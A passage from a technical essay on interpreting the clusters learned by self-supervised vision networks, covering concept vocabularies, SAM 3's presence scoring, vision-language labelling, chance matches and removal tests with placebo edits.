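| MAE | 13.5 | 15.1 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

DINOv2's clusters follow shape almost perfectly. This fits the small gains from texture labels in 2022 but contrasts with the experiments in which networks relied more on texture, such as an elephant's skin, than on shape, such as a cat's outline. The type of image may explain the difference. The low scores for colour and texture don't mean that DINOv2's features lack this information, because one set of clusters can't match four independent properties at once. A finer clustering might divide each shape by colour.

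In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could interpret newer networks. They used sparse autoencoders to split each network's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a supervised ViT-Base, 79.6 for DINOv3 and 71 for DINOv2. Participants also agreed more with each other in their written descriptions of the supervised network's features.

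A supervised network therefore scored higher than its self-supervised counterparts even when the score did not depend on ImageNet's labels. ImageNet still had some influence, because Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for classifying its images. They found no significant correlation between their scores and accuracy on ImageNet, unlike the 2022 result. With only six networks, this is weak evidence that no correlation exists. Single features may also behave differently from clusters.

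DINOv2 also has features that would be hard to name with the 2022 labels. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) analysed the network with a learned dictionary of 32,000 features. Some responded to object boundaries or visual cues for depth, and others to lighting or motion blur across the whole scene. One group, called "Elsewhere" detectors, implements a learned form of negation. A reverse probe could miss clusters based on such features, even if every expert labelled its own concepts correctly.

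## Fixed and open vocabularies

*Vocabulary coverage* is the share of a network's grouping criteria that a concept list has words for. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because the criteria are unknown, but a gap in the list has recognisable effects. Suppose a network puts 1,280 photographs of camouflaged animals in one cluster, and no expert model has a label for camouflage. If the photographs share no listed concept, no label predicts the cluster well and it looks meaningless. If 70% of them show leaves, compared with 10% of the whole collection, "leaves" gets a large weight in the reverse probe, and a researcher may well name the cluster after them.

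Counting how many of the photographs that show leaves are in the cluster would reveal the mistake. In this example, about 128,000 ImageNet photographs show leaves, and only 896 of them are in the cluster. The cluster must also depend on something that the list has no word for.

### How coarse a long list can be

Laina and colleagues trained a linear model to predict an image's ImageNet class from 1,343 expert labels. It was right for only 46.8% of images, even though there were more labels than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so the labels are informative, but many of them are much broader than ImageNet's classes. For example, ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog, and the experts mostly return "dog". If nothing else in the labels distinguished the breeds, the model would identify the right breed for about one dog in 120.

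Laina and colleagues left out experts trained on finer categories, such as the species in the iNaturalist collection, because ImageNet's labels already include fine categories. That is reasonable when the probe also receives ImageNet's labels. But the probe did not receive them in the tests on ObjectNet and Places-365, so the vocabulary was coarser there.

The 46.8% depends on more than coverage. Dogs make up about 12% of ImageNet, so they can account for at most 12 of the 53 points the model lost. Other fine distinctions, such as those between bird species, probably account for many more, but expert errors and the limits of a linear model may too. To isolate coverage, a researcher could match each of the 1,000 classes by hand to the most specific word on the list. If the classes matched only 400 different words, even perfect experts could identify only 40% of the images from the name of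 the main object. Labels for the surroundings might raise that figure.

### How SAM 3 checks for any noun phrase

Open-vocabulary models replace the fixed list with whatever phrases the user supplies. CLIP already played this part in the 2022 set, though with only eight sentences. A much stronger option is SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in an image. It works in four steps:

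1. One encoder turns the image into feature vectors, and another does the same for the phrase.
2. A further set of layers adjusts the image's vectors according to the phrase.
3. A decoder proposes up to 200 objects, each with a box, an outline and a score for how well it matches the phrase.
4. A *presence head* gives the whole image a single score for whether the phrase applies anywhere in it.

The final score of each proposed object i is a product:

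sᵢ = p(object i matches | phrase is present) × p(phrase is present)

SAM 3 keeps an object if its match score multiplied by the image's presence score is at least 0.5. Suppose the phrase is "guitar" and the photograph shows a cellist. The cello might get a match score of 0.8, but if the presence score is 0.2, the product is 0.16 and SAM 3 returns nothing. Carion and colleagues separated the two scores because recognising an object often requires the rest of the picture, while finding its outline is a local task. During training, the match scores count only for images that contain what the phrase describes, so that part of the model never has to learn when to reject a phrase altogether.

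Multiplying the presence score by the best match score can be too strict for presence labels. Scores of 0.65 and 0.7 are each high enough for a "yes", but their product is 0.46. A researcher who needs only presence could use the presence score alone, after checking a cut-off on labelled photographs.

Much of SAM 3's ability to reject phrases comes from *hard negatives*, phrases that do not apply to an image but that a model could easily accept. For the cellist, "guitar" would be one. Meta's team used language models and a catalogue of 22.4 million entries, based on Wikidata, to find suitable phrases. The main training set has 5.2 million images and 4 million different phrases, and 88.5% of its image–phrase pairs are negative. Carion and colleagues measured the effect by training smaller versions with different numbers of hard negatives:

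| Hard negatives per image | Presence (MCC) | Outlines (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The presence column gives the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which compares yes-or-no answers with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. Perfect answers score 1, and answers unrelated to the truth score 0. Hard negatives raised the presence score considerably but had almost no effect on the outlines. In a separate comparison, adding the presence head raised MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the outline score from 65.4% to 63.4%. Both changes therefore improve the yes-or-no answers that presence labels depend on.

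The full model reached an MCC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. If half of the test pairs were positive and both kinds of error were equally common, the model would be wrong 9% of the time and people 3%. For a concept that appears in 1% of photographs, a 9% error rate would mean that only about 9% of the "yes" labels were correct. That share should be higher in practice, because the benchmark includes many hard negatives, while most photographs in an ordinary collection contain nothing resembling, say, a flute.

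SAM 3 also clearly outperforms earlier open-vocabulary detectors. It scored 54.1 on the benchmark's main measure, which multiplies MCC by the outline score, compared with 24.6 for OWLv2, the strongest alternative, and 3.3 for GroundingDINO. The benchmark counts only detections scored above 0.5, and GroundingDINO's scores tend to be low, which partly explains its result.

An open vocabulary does not guarantee fine distinctions. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised categories outside its training data, such as types of aircraft, without further training. It may therefore be of little help in labelling a cluster of one rare dog breed. It also accepts only simple noun phrases with one or two attributes, so "man playing a French horn" is outside its scope.

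Words can also be ambiguous. A fixed list usually comes with definitions, but a user who types "mouse" could mean the animal or the device, and people disagree about what counts as "large" or "cozy". In part of the benchmark, three annotators labelled each phrase, and SAM 3 got credit for matching any one annotator. This scoring is fair to the model, but a concept label needs to mean the same thing throughout a collection.

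Checking many phrases is also slow. A fixed-list expert scores all its classes in one pass, whereas SAM 3 takes one phrase at a time. At 30 milliseconds per image, checking ImageNet for 1,343 phrases would take about 600 days on one H200 graphics card. The actual time would be shorter because the image encoder, the largest part of the model, can run once per image and its output can be reused for every phrase.

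### Phrases that SAM 3 rejects

A model that accepts any phrase may still fail to find what the phrase describes. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) ran SAM 3 on 15 sets of photographs, each showing a particular property, and on ordinary categories from other collections. They counted how often it returned at least one object. The median share of photographs with a detection was 99% for ordinary categories and 91% for shadows, glass and mirrors. It was 2% for objects that stand out from their surroundings or blend into them, and zero for edges and the centre lines of shapes. SAM 3.1, a later version, gave nearly identical results.

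This is mostly because of the presence score. SAM 3's second output is a map of where the phrase applies across the whole image. Wu and colleagues read this map before the presence score could suppress it. The table compares the two outputs for different phrases on the same photographs. The last column gives the IoU between the map and the true region.

| Photographs | Phrase | Share with a detection | IoU of the map |
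|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | "glass" | 93% | 0.878 |
| Glass | "see-through object" | 1% | 0.840 |
| Camouflaged animals | The animal's name | 67% | 0.797 |
| Camouflaged animals | "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.767 |
| Camouflaged animals | "camouflaged object" | 2% | 0.473 |

For glass, the wording changes the detections almost completely but hardly affects the map. Wu and colleagues compared a plain noun with a descriptive phrase in 18 pairs, and the noun produced more detections in every pair. When they set the presence score to 1 for "camouflaged object", the IoU of the detections rose from 0.010 to 0.469, so the decoder had found the regions and only the presence score had removed them.

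A researcher who used SAM 3's detections to label the camouflage cluster would get a column of zeros for "camouflaged object". The probe would find no link, and the researcher might conclude that camouflage was unrelated to the cluster. The complete failure on edges could also matter for naming what newer networks have learned, because some of DINOv2's features respond to object boundaries.

With the presence score set to 1 everywhere, SAM 3 could never reject a phrase, so this setting does not work for presence labels. The maps alone are not enough either. Every photograph in the 15 sets contained the property, so good overlap shows only that the map marks the right region when there is one. For "camouflaged object", the map might also mark a clearly visible dog. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a separate presence decoder with photographs that people had verified to lack the property.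 A researcher could do the same for a particular criterion, but would first have to suspect that it was relevant.

### Asking, captioning and reading features

A vision-language model accepts whole questions, so its prompts are not limited to noun phrases. In *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), such a model gives a yes-or-no label for each concept in each image, and a segmentation model produces a mask showing where the concept is. If the label is "no", the mask is erased. This should remove many of the stray regions that a segmenter produces, but a wrong "no" also erases a correct mask. Ding and colleagues do not report how accurate the labels are, and warn only that noisy labels can impose a wrong interpretation on the network under study.

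For SAM 3's benchmark, Meta's team trained a version of the language model Llama 3.2 to check whether the outlines for a phrase were complete. Replacing SAM 3's presence score with this checker's score raised MCC from 0.82 to 0.86. The checker was trained on millions of human decisions about this task, so an ordinary vision-language model may well do worse.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how vision transformers connect simple pictures with abstract ideas, such as fire with "angry". The researchers collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words. GPT-5-nano first listed ten visible things for each reference image. The researchers combined these lists into a vocabulary for each abstract word, then had every image checked against every item in the vocabulary for its word.

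People who saw an icon with ten of its labels marked an average of 0.68 labels as not visible, so about 93% of the labels were acceptable. They were not asked which visible things the labels had missed, so the test estimates precision but not recall. Icons are also much simpler than photographs, with few small or half-hidden objects.

It takes less compute to have a model write one caption per image and extract the concepts from the text. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) tested this with captions from two vision-language models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT. A language model judged whether each caption implied a given concept. The paper compared the results with labels from features a sparse autoencoder learned from CLIP's activations. The table shows the average F1 for six collections with human labels.

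| Kind of concept | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-NeXT captions | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Textures | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Backgrounds | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Facial attributes | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Emotions | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Captions often fail because they are too general, for example when "dotted pattern" becomes "pattern". They can also omit details that the captioning model wasn't prompted to report, so a caption that doesn't mention a pattern is weak evidence that the image has none. Captions do best on actions, which people normally mention when they describe a picture.

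The comparison favours the learned features, however, because only they were tuned. For each concept, Choi and Lim used labelled training images to choose the best-matching feature and the cut-off that gave the highest F1. The method also needs labelled examples of every concept. Expert models are supposed to save that labelling work, although a modest sample per concept might be enough. The features come from CLIP, so a property that CLIP does not represent cannot get a label, however many examples there are.

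None of these results shows that learned features are better than asking a model about each concept directly. Choi and Lim did not ask BLIP-2 or LLaVA-NeXT about one concept at a time, and the MCC and F1 figures come from different images and concepts. A fair test would run all the methods on the same few thousand labelled photographs.

The photograph of the man playing a French horn in a park, with an empty folding chair behind him, shows how the gaps differ. The labels in this example are invented.

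| Method | Possible labels | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list experts | Man, French horn, park | No word for playing the horn |
| SAM 3 | French horn, folding chair | Actions and relations |
| Questions to a vision-language model | Folding chair, playing music | Anything nobody asks about |
| Caption | Man, playing, French horn, park | The chair, materials and textures |
| Learned features | Park, brass instrument | Concepts with no matching feature or no labelled examples |

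Groups can also be built from named concepts from the start. In *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space*, Uddin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce between 131 and 453 concept scores that follow CLIP's similarities, dropped the concepts it had learned poorly, and formed new categories from the remaining scores. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was 92.6%, close to the 93.4% of a method without named concepts. Each group comes with a list of its most active concepts. Because the method forms new groups, it does not explain why another network formed the groups it did. The scores are graded, so they may also suffer from leakage.

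### Naming from the strongest images

All the methods so far label images independently of how the features group them. Another approach is to show a vision-language model the images that activate a feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. Choi and Lim named their features this way with GPT-4o, though only for readers' convenience.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026), Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues studied how networks respond to unfamiliar images. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of a vision transformer and had GPT-5.5 complete a sentence about "the main thing this neuron does". One of the prompt's three worked examples had the answer "spiders on a spider web". The study's text describes using the 25 images that most strongly activate each feature, but the prompt and a figure caption both show nine.

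This approach needs no word list, so it can produce a name that no fixed vocabulary contains, such as "animals hidden among leaves". It also takes few requests, at most 2,048 per layer, because each autoencoder for the transformer had 2,048 features. Asking about 1,343 concepts in every ImageNet photograph would take 1.7 billion answers, although one request can cover many concepts.

The model sees only a tiny and unusual part of the feature's activity. Each image activated 128 or 384 of the 2,048 features, depending on the layer. The average feature was therefore active for at least 6% of images, or about 80,000 ImageNet photographs. The nine images the model sees are about 0.01% of that number, and the name may not suit the weaker activations at all.

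The images that activate a feature most strongly can also share something incidental. According to Choi and Lim, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photographs show a beach. Even if a feature responds to these turtles in any surroundings, there is a 60% chance that at least seven of nine randomly chosen turtle photographs show a beach. The vision-language model could reasonably answer "turtles on sand". With labels for the whole collection, a researcher could see that turtles under water activate the feature just as strongly and that empty beaches do not.

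Karmacharya and colleagues tested their names on other images, but GPT-5.5 was also the judge. They instructed it to reject a name only if the name clearly did not describe the image. It accepted names more often for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The same lenient rule applied to both, so the difference is informative, but the acceptance rates are weak evidence of the names' accuracy. A vague name such as "grid-like patterns" would pass easily. Testing a cluster's name would also require images from outside the cluster, because a name that fits every image does not explain what distinguishes the cluster.

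### Names that fit by chance

A larger vocabulary makes a coincidental match between a word and a feature more likely. How much this matters depends mainly on how many images the name is based on.

Suppose a network's 1,000 clusters were random groups of 1,280 photographs, and each word on a list applied to 10% of all photographs. With 1,343 words, the highest share of photographs in any cluster that any one word applied to would be about 14%. With SAM 3's 4 million training phrases, it would be about 16%. Making the list three thousand times longer hardly changes the result, so a concept that appears in 80% of a cluster is not a coincidence with either list.

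Rare phrases need more care. If a phrase applies to one photograph in a thousand, a cluster of 1,000 photographs would contain about one example on average. Among 4 million such phrases and 1,000 clusters, the largest count arising by chance would be about 13. That is only about 1% of the cluster but more than ten times the expected number, so ranking phrases by this ratio could put a meaningless one at the top.

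Nine images protect against false names much less than 25 do. Suppose a feature's strongest images have nothing in common, and the vision-language model's vocabulary contains 10,000 general phrases, such as "round shapes" or "soft light", that each fit 30% of photographs. The chance that a given phrase fits all nine images is 0.3⁹, or about 0.00002. On average, 0.2 phrases per feature would then fit by chance, giving about 400 false names across 2,048 features. If a phrase only has to fit seven of the nine images, about 43 phrases per feature would qualify. If it has to fit all of 25 images, false names practically disappear, so the number of images Karmacharya and colleagues used matters a lot.

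People also accept many random matches. In the icon study, Ding and colleagues showed some participants lists of ten words that belonged to other icons. The participants marked an average of 8.36 words per list as not visible, so about 1.6 seemed to fit by accident. Annotators also judged whether a concrete concept, such as fire, had a specific relation to the abstract word it was supposed to support. They found a relation in 74.6% of the real pairs, but also in 22.9% of the pairs with a mismatched word.

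Another result from the same study shows why the number of tests matters. Ding and colleagues checked whether the concepts that were important inside the network also occurred often with the abstract word in training captions. For 100 abstract words with ten images each, 14.1% of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, but none were after correction for the number of tests. None of these studies tested the effect of vocabulary length directly by varying the word list and counting the false names that resulted.

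A researcher could test whether names fit by coincidence by drawing random groups of images, each the same size as a real cluster, and naming them with the same procedure. If the names for random groups fit nearly as well as the names for real clusters, the procedure is finding coincidences. Testing the names on new images would also help, since a phrase that fitted the original nine images by luck will usually fail on nine others.

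## When a matching concept explains the grouping

A name can pass the test against random groups without explaining why the network grouped the images. Suppose "person" applies to 90% of the photographs in one cluster and 10% in the nearest other cluster. That difference is far too large to be a coincidence, but the network may be responding to skin colour, indoor light or the framing of a portrait, all of which usually occur with a person.

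### From a match to a reason

The claim that a network groups these photographs *because* they show people needs four premises:

1. The label is right, so the photographs labelled "person" do show people.
2. The label predicts the cluster.
3. No property that usually accompanies people predicts the cluster better.
4. Changing the property would move the image. Without the person, but with everything else the same, the photograph would fall into another cluster.

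A reverse probe tests only whether the experts' labels predict the cluster. Its score depends only on those labels and the cluster numbers. It does not use the true labels, and errors that an expert shares with the network can even raise the score, as in the example of the cellos and guitars. If a "skin colour" label had the same value as "person" for every photograph, swapping the two would leave the score unchanged, whichever of them the network responds to. The data also contain no photographs in which the person has been removed but the room is unchanged.

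The probe's weights compare the concepts on its list, but the penalty on large weights spreads the weight across labels that occur together, and a property without a label gets none. The 2022 vocabulary has "skin" as a material and "natural light" as a scene attribute, but it has few labels for framing beyond the style "portrait".

### Photographs that show one property without the other

A researcher can look for photographs that have some of the properties but not others. The table gives invented counts for the "person" cluster and its nearest neighbour, each with 1,280 photographs.

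| What the photograph shows | "Person" cluster | Nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Person with visible skin | 1,146 | 94 |
| Person without visible skin | 6 | 34 |
| Skin-coloured object, no person | 25 | 5 |
| Neither | 103 | 1,147 |

Guessing the cluster from "person" is right for 90.0% of these photographs, and guessing from skin colour is right for 91.9%. The difference comes entirely from the 70 photographs that show a person or skin colour but not both. Skin colour gives the right cluster for most of them, but these photographs may be unusual in other ways. For example, the people without visible skin could be divers, and the network may have separated their photographs because of the blue water.

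Self-supervised networks do seem to confuse properties in this way. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) divides the similarity of two feature vectors among pairs of image regions. For photographs of fish, the similarity in SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP came mainly from the people in the pictures and hardly at all from the fish. If K-means put such photographs in one cluster, a "fish" label could predict very well which images were in it, even though they were grouped because of the people.

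Kauffmann and colleagues also tested how a logo affects a classifier built on CLIP's features. CLIP seemed to represent photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. The classifier distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers inserted a logo into every image. The logo therefore affects how well CLIP's features work for classification, although the 4.5-point drop also shows that the classifier relied mostly on other information.

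They suggest that cropping during training made SimCLR and Barlow Twins sensitive to people, because a person in the middle of a picture often appears in both crops taken from it. Editing a photograph can show what a trained network responds to, but to test whether cropping caused that response, researchers would have to train another copy with different crops.

### One classifier with two sets of explanations

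If a concept's match reflected only the network, the choice of photographs used to find it should matter little. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into the 365 Places classes. They explained the same classifier twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections are parts of Broden and have human labels, so errors by expert models cannot explain any difference between the two explanations.

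One of their methods is very close to a reverse probe. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts in the image. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Predicted scene | Using ADE20K | Using Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
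| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Names for single units changed too. Network dissection named 123 units with both collections, and 60 of them (69 according to the paper's appendix) got very different names. Unit 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. A unit that responded to two things could deserve both names, but only seven of the 69 units passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04 for both.

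A third method looks for the direction in the classifier's features that separates images with a concept from images without it. For 32 fairly common concepts, the directions found with the two collections had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Each direction still worked well on the collection used to find it.

The classifier was the same throughout, so the differences must come from the images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Pascal's bedrooms often show a person or an animal asleep on the bed. This doesn't prove either explanation wrong. ADE20K has only about 100 images with dogs, so a regression could easily miss a real effect of dogs on the classifier. But "dog" may equally have got its weight for cornfields from a few country scenes in Pascal that happened to include a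 dog.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the network's training images. Laina and colleagues largely met this condition by labelling ImageNet. The drawback is that coincidences in ImageNet then affect both the network and the probe. If most of its turtles are on beaches, for example, both learn from images that pair turtles with beaches.

Expert models make it fairly easy to check a name on a second collection of photographs. A researcher could label the new photographs, assign them to the existing cluster centres and fit the probe again. A concept that keeps a large weight in both collections is more likely to explain the grouping than one that loses it. A second collection is unlikely to separate people from skin colour, though, because the two would appear together in almost any collection.

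The same study tested how many concepts people can handle. The 125 participants marked which listed concepts they could see in an image, then guessed which of four scenes the classifier had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised (%) | Correct guesses (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
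| 10 example images | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

Individual results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so the small advantage of concepts over example images could be chance. The fall in recognition is clearer, with participants missing more than two fifths of the concepts present when they were shown 32. Even so, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A reverse probe gives each cluster over a thousand weights, so a researcher has to shorten the list before anyone can compare it with the photographs, and shortening it makes it easier to drop the property that matters.

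### Concepts that are hard to learn

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that a concept cannot correctly explain a class if the concept is harder to learn than the class. If a network recognises bedrooms better than beds, it is unlikely to recognise bedrooms *by* their beds.

To measure this, they trained linear models to predict Broden's concepts from the features of a ResNet-18. They scored each model by normalised average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs as if every concept were equally common. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the Places classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five concepts that best explained it in another method all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

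The comparison puts the concepts at a disadvantage, because the classifier had learned each scene class from about 4,900 photographs on average, whereas some concepts had little more than ten examples. A low score may therefore mean that the linear model had too few examples, even if the network's features contain the concept. A random ranking would score about 0.3%, because the researchers set the assumed frequency at one image in 365, so 7.6% is more than 25 times the score expected by chance.

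A concept can affect the result even if it is hard for a linear model to predict. Suppose a network detects only the 30% of toilets that face the camera. A linear model would predict "toilet" poorly, but removing the toilet from those photographs could well change the result. A linear model can also fail where K-means succeeds, as with the red and blue shapes.

An object can affect which cluster a photograph falls into even if the network has no concept of that object. If the network responds only to skin colour, erasing a person also removes the skin and may move the photograph to another cluster. "Person" is still a misleading name for the criterion. Poor learnability is a reason to doubt a name, but it rules the name out only if the feature vector does not change at all when the concept does.

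### Removing units from a network

Bau and colleagues (2020) directly tested the causal role of units inside a network by setting selected units of a VGG-16 scene classifier to zero. They left the other units alone and did not retrain the classifier. They then measured how well it could tell each type of scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

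| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" accuracy (%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0 | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| All 492 others | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Network dissection had matched the four most important units to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene similarly lowered the network's accuracy on that scene, to 53.0% on average. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on new ones, so the effect isn't just due to a lucky selection of units.

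Removing these units makes the classifier worse at recognising ski resorts, which shows that it needs them for that task. This is weaker evidence that the units' names are correct, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much harm their removal caused. A unit called "snow" might respond to any large white area, and removing it would harm the recognition of ski resorts just as much.

The researchers' experiment with an image generator is a better test of the names. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they set to zero the 20 units whose activations overlapped most with trees. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. When the researchers instead switched on 20 "door" units, doors appeared on buildings but almost never in the sky or on trees. Units chosen because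 they matched a concept therefore did control it, though nearly half of the tree area remained.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present and removing it takes away the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben considers the 0.04 cut-off for naming units far too low, and cites an earlier removal study in which performance on a class fell by only about 8% on average. Removing 20 units at once had a much larger effect in a 2020 study, but that also suggests that a concept's role is spread over many units.

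None of this carries over to clusters, because a cluster is a region of feature space that K-means marks out afterwards, not a part of the network that can be switched off. A researcher could set some units to zero and see which photographs change clusters, but this would show which units affect the grouping, not which property of the photographs does. The effect might also be small, because after Laina and colleagues rescaled the features, 20 of ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers accounted for only about 1% of the total variation that K-means uses.

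### When an edit moves an image

For a cluster, the thing to change is the photograph. Let a be the centre of its present cluster, b another centre, z its feature vector and d the change in that vector after an edit. The photograph's margin is how much closer it is to a than to b, in squared distance:

m = ‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖²

After the edit, the photograph is closer to b if

2d · (b − a) > m

Only the part of the change that points from one centre towards the other affects the grouping. In the opening example of six photographs, the indoor centre was (8, 7), the outdoor centre was (2, 2) and the dog on the sofa was at (7, 8), with a margin of 59. An edit that moves the dog photograph by (−4, −3), a distance of 5, gives 78 on the left side, which exceeds the margin, so the photograph becomes "outdoors". An edit that moves it by (−5, 6), a distance of 7.8, gives 0, so it stays "indoors" despite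 the larger change.

For this reason, measuring how much the features change is not enough. In *CI-JEPA*, Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) measured such changes in a self-supervised network trained on photographs of flowers. Covering the centre of the flower moved the feature vector by 4.42 on average, tinting the background by 3.48 and blurring it by 2.83. This order suggests that the network is more sensitive to the flower than to its surroundings. But, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge, the edits differed in area and strength. The distances also don't show whether any image would change clusters.

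*Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) calculates how to alter an example from one cluster until it reaches another. In a test on small images of handwritten digits, a zero altered towards the cluster of twos became a blend of both digits at the boundary. The method alters the numbers that K-means receives, which in that case came straight from the images. With a deep network, the altered feature vector might not correspond to any photograph, so a researcher has to edit the photograph and run the network again.

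### A removal test for clusters

To test whether people hold the "person" cluster together, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 200 photographs from the cluster that people have confirmed to show a person.
2. Erase the person from each and fill the gap with plausible background.
3. Make a *placebo edit* of each original, using the same tool to erase and refill an area of equal size without the person.
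4. Compute the feature vectors of all the edited photographs, rescale them as before and assign them to the old cluster centres. Running K-means again could move photographs for other reasons.
5. Subtract the share that changed clusters after the placebo edit from the share that changed after the removal.

Suppose 100 photographs move only after the person is removed, 10 move only after the placebo edit, 20 move after both and 70 never move. Removing the person then moves 60% of the 200 photographs and the placebo edit moves 15%, a difference of 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points at 95% confidence. Without the placebo edit, the researcher would have attributed all 60% to the person.

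The researcher can also do the reverse, inserting a person into photographs from neighbouring clusters and counting how many move into the "person" cluster. If removing people moves photographs out but inserting them brings none in, a person is probably necessary for membership in the cluster but not sufficient. Where the photographs move also matters, because some of the 1,000 clusters differ very little from their neighbours. A move from one cluster of portraits to another is weak evidence that the grouping depends on people.

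Removing the person also removes the skin and the central subject, so several explanations for the grouping remain possible. Narrower edits can distinguish between them. The table shows whether a photograph should leave the cluster if the network relied on only one property.

| Edit | Person | Skin colour | Indoor light | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the person | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
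| Replace the person with a bronze statue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour the skin green | No | Yes | No | No |
| Change the light to daylight | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Move the person to the edge | No | No | No | Yes |

The "perhaps" for daylight is there because daylight also changes the colour of the skin. Few edits change exactly one thing, so several results together are more convincing than any single one.

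### Object-removal experiments

Researchers have recently run such tests on models that answer questions about images or describe them. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used the control closest to the placebo edit above. They erased objects from COCO photographs and asked vision-language models whether the object was there. For two models, they also erased background areas of similar size and measured the change in the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer.

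Erasing the object typically changed the log-odds by 2.8 to 3.8, which is a factor of at least 16 in the odds. The placebo edits typically changed the log-odds by 0.32 to 0.41, a factor of at most about 1.5, so editing by itself had a real but much smaller effect. A cluster test might give a less clear result, because these questions named the erased object, while a cluster depends on everything in the feature vector.

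Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, show that removal works on a larger scale. GPT-4o listed the objects in each photograph, SAM 3 outlined them, and an image generator, Nano Banana 2, removed them one at a time, producing 1,306 edited versions of 307 scenes. People and 19 vision-language models described the original and edited images, and the researchers measured how much each removal changed the descriptions.

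When one group of people predicted which object mattered most to another group, the two groups agreed for 73% of scenes. The models agreed with people for 57% to 65%, partly because large objects affected the models' descriptions too much. Heat maps of one model's attention could not replace removing objects, because the two methods tended to rank the objects in opposite orders, with average rank correlations between −0.24 and −0.34.

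The study left out sky, walls and ground, as well as any object that covered more than 30% of the image, because removing such large areas means too much of the image has to be generated. The same limit would apply to clusters that seem to depend on grass or snow. For these, researchers could replace the whole background, as Lowe and colleagues did. Their experiment comes closest to a removal test for clusters, but it measured how well the clusters matched the object classes overall. Neither it nor any of the other experiments counted how many photographs changed clusters.

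Textures and materials have no outline for a mask to follow. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removes concepts by giving an image generator a written instruction, which could turn a striped shirt into a plain one. An instruction gives less control over the rest of the picture than a mask does, so the placebo edit would need to change something else by as much, such as the colour of the curtains.

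### Traces and side effects of editing

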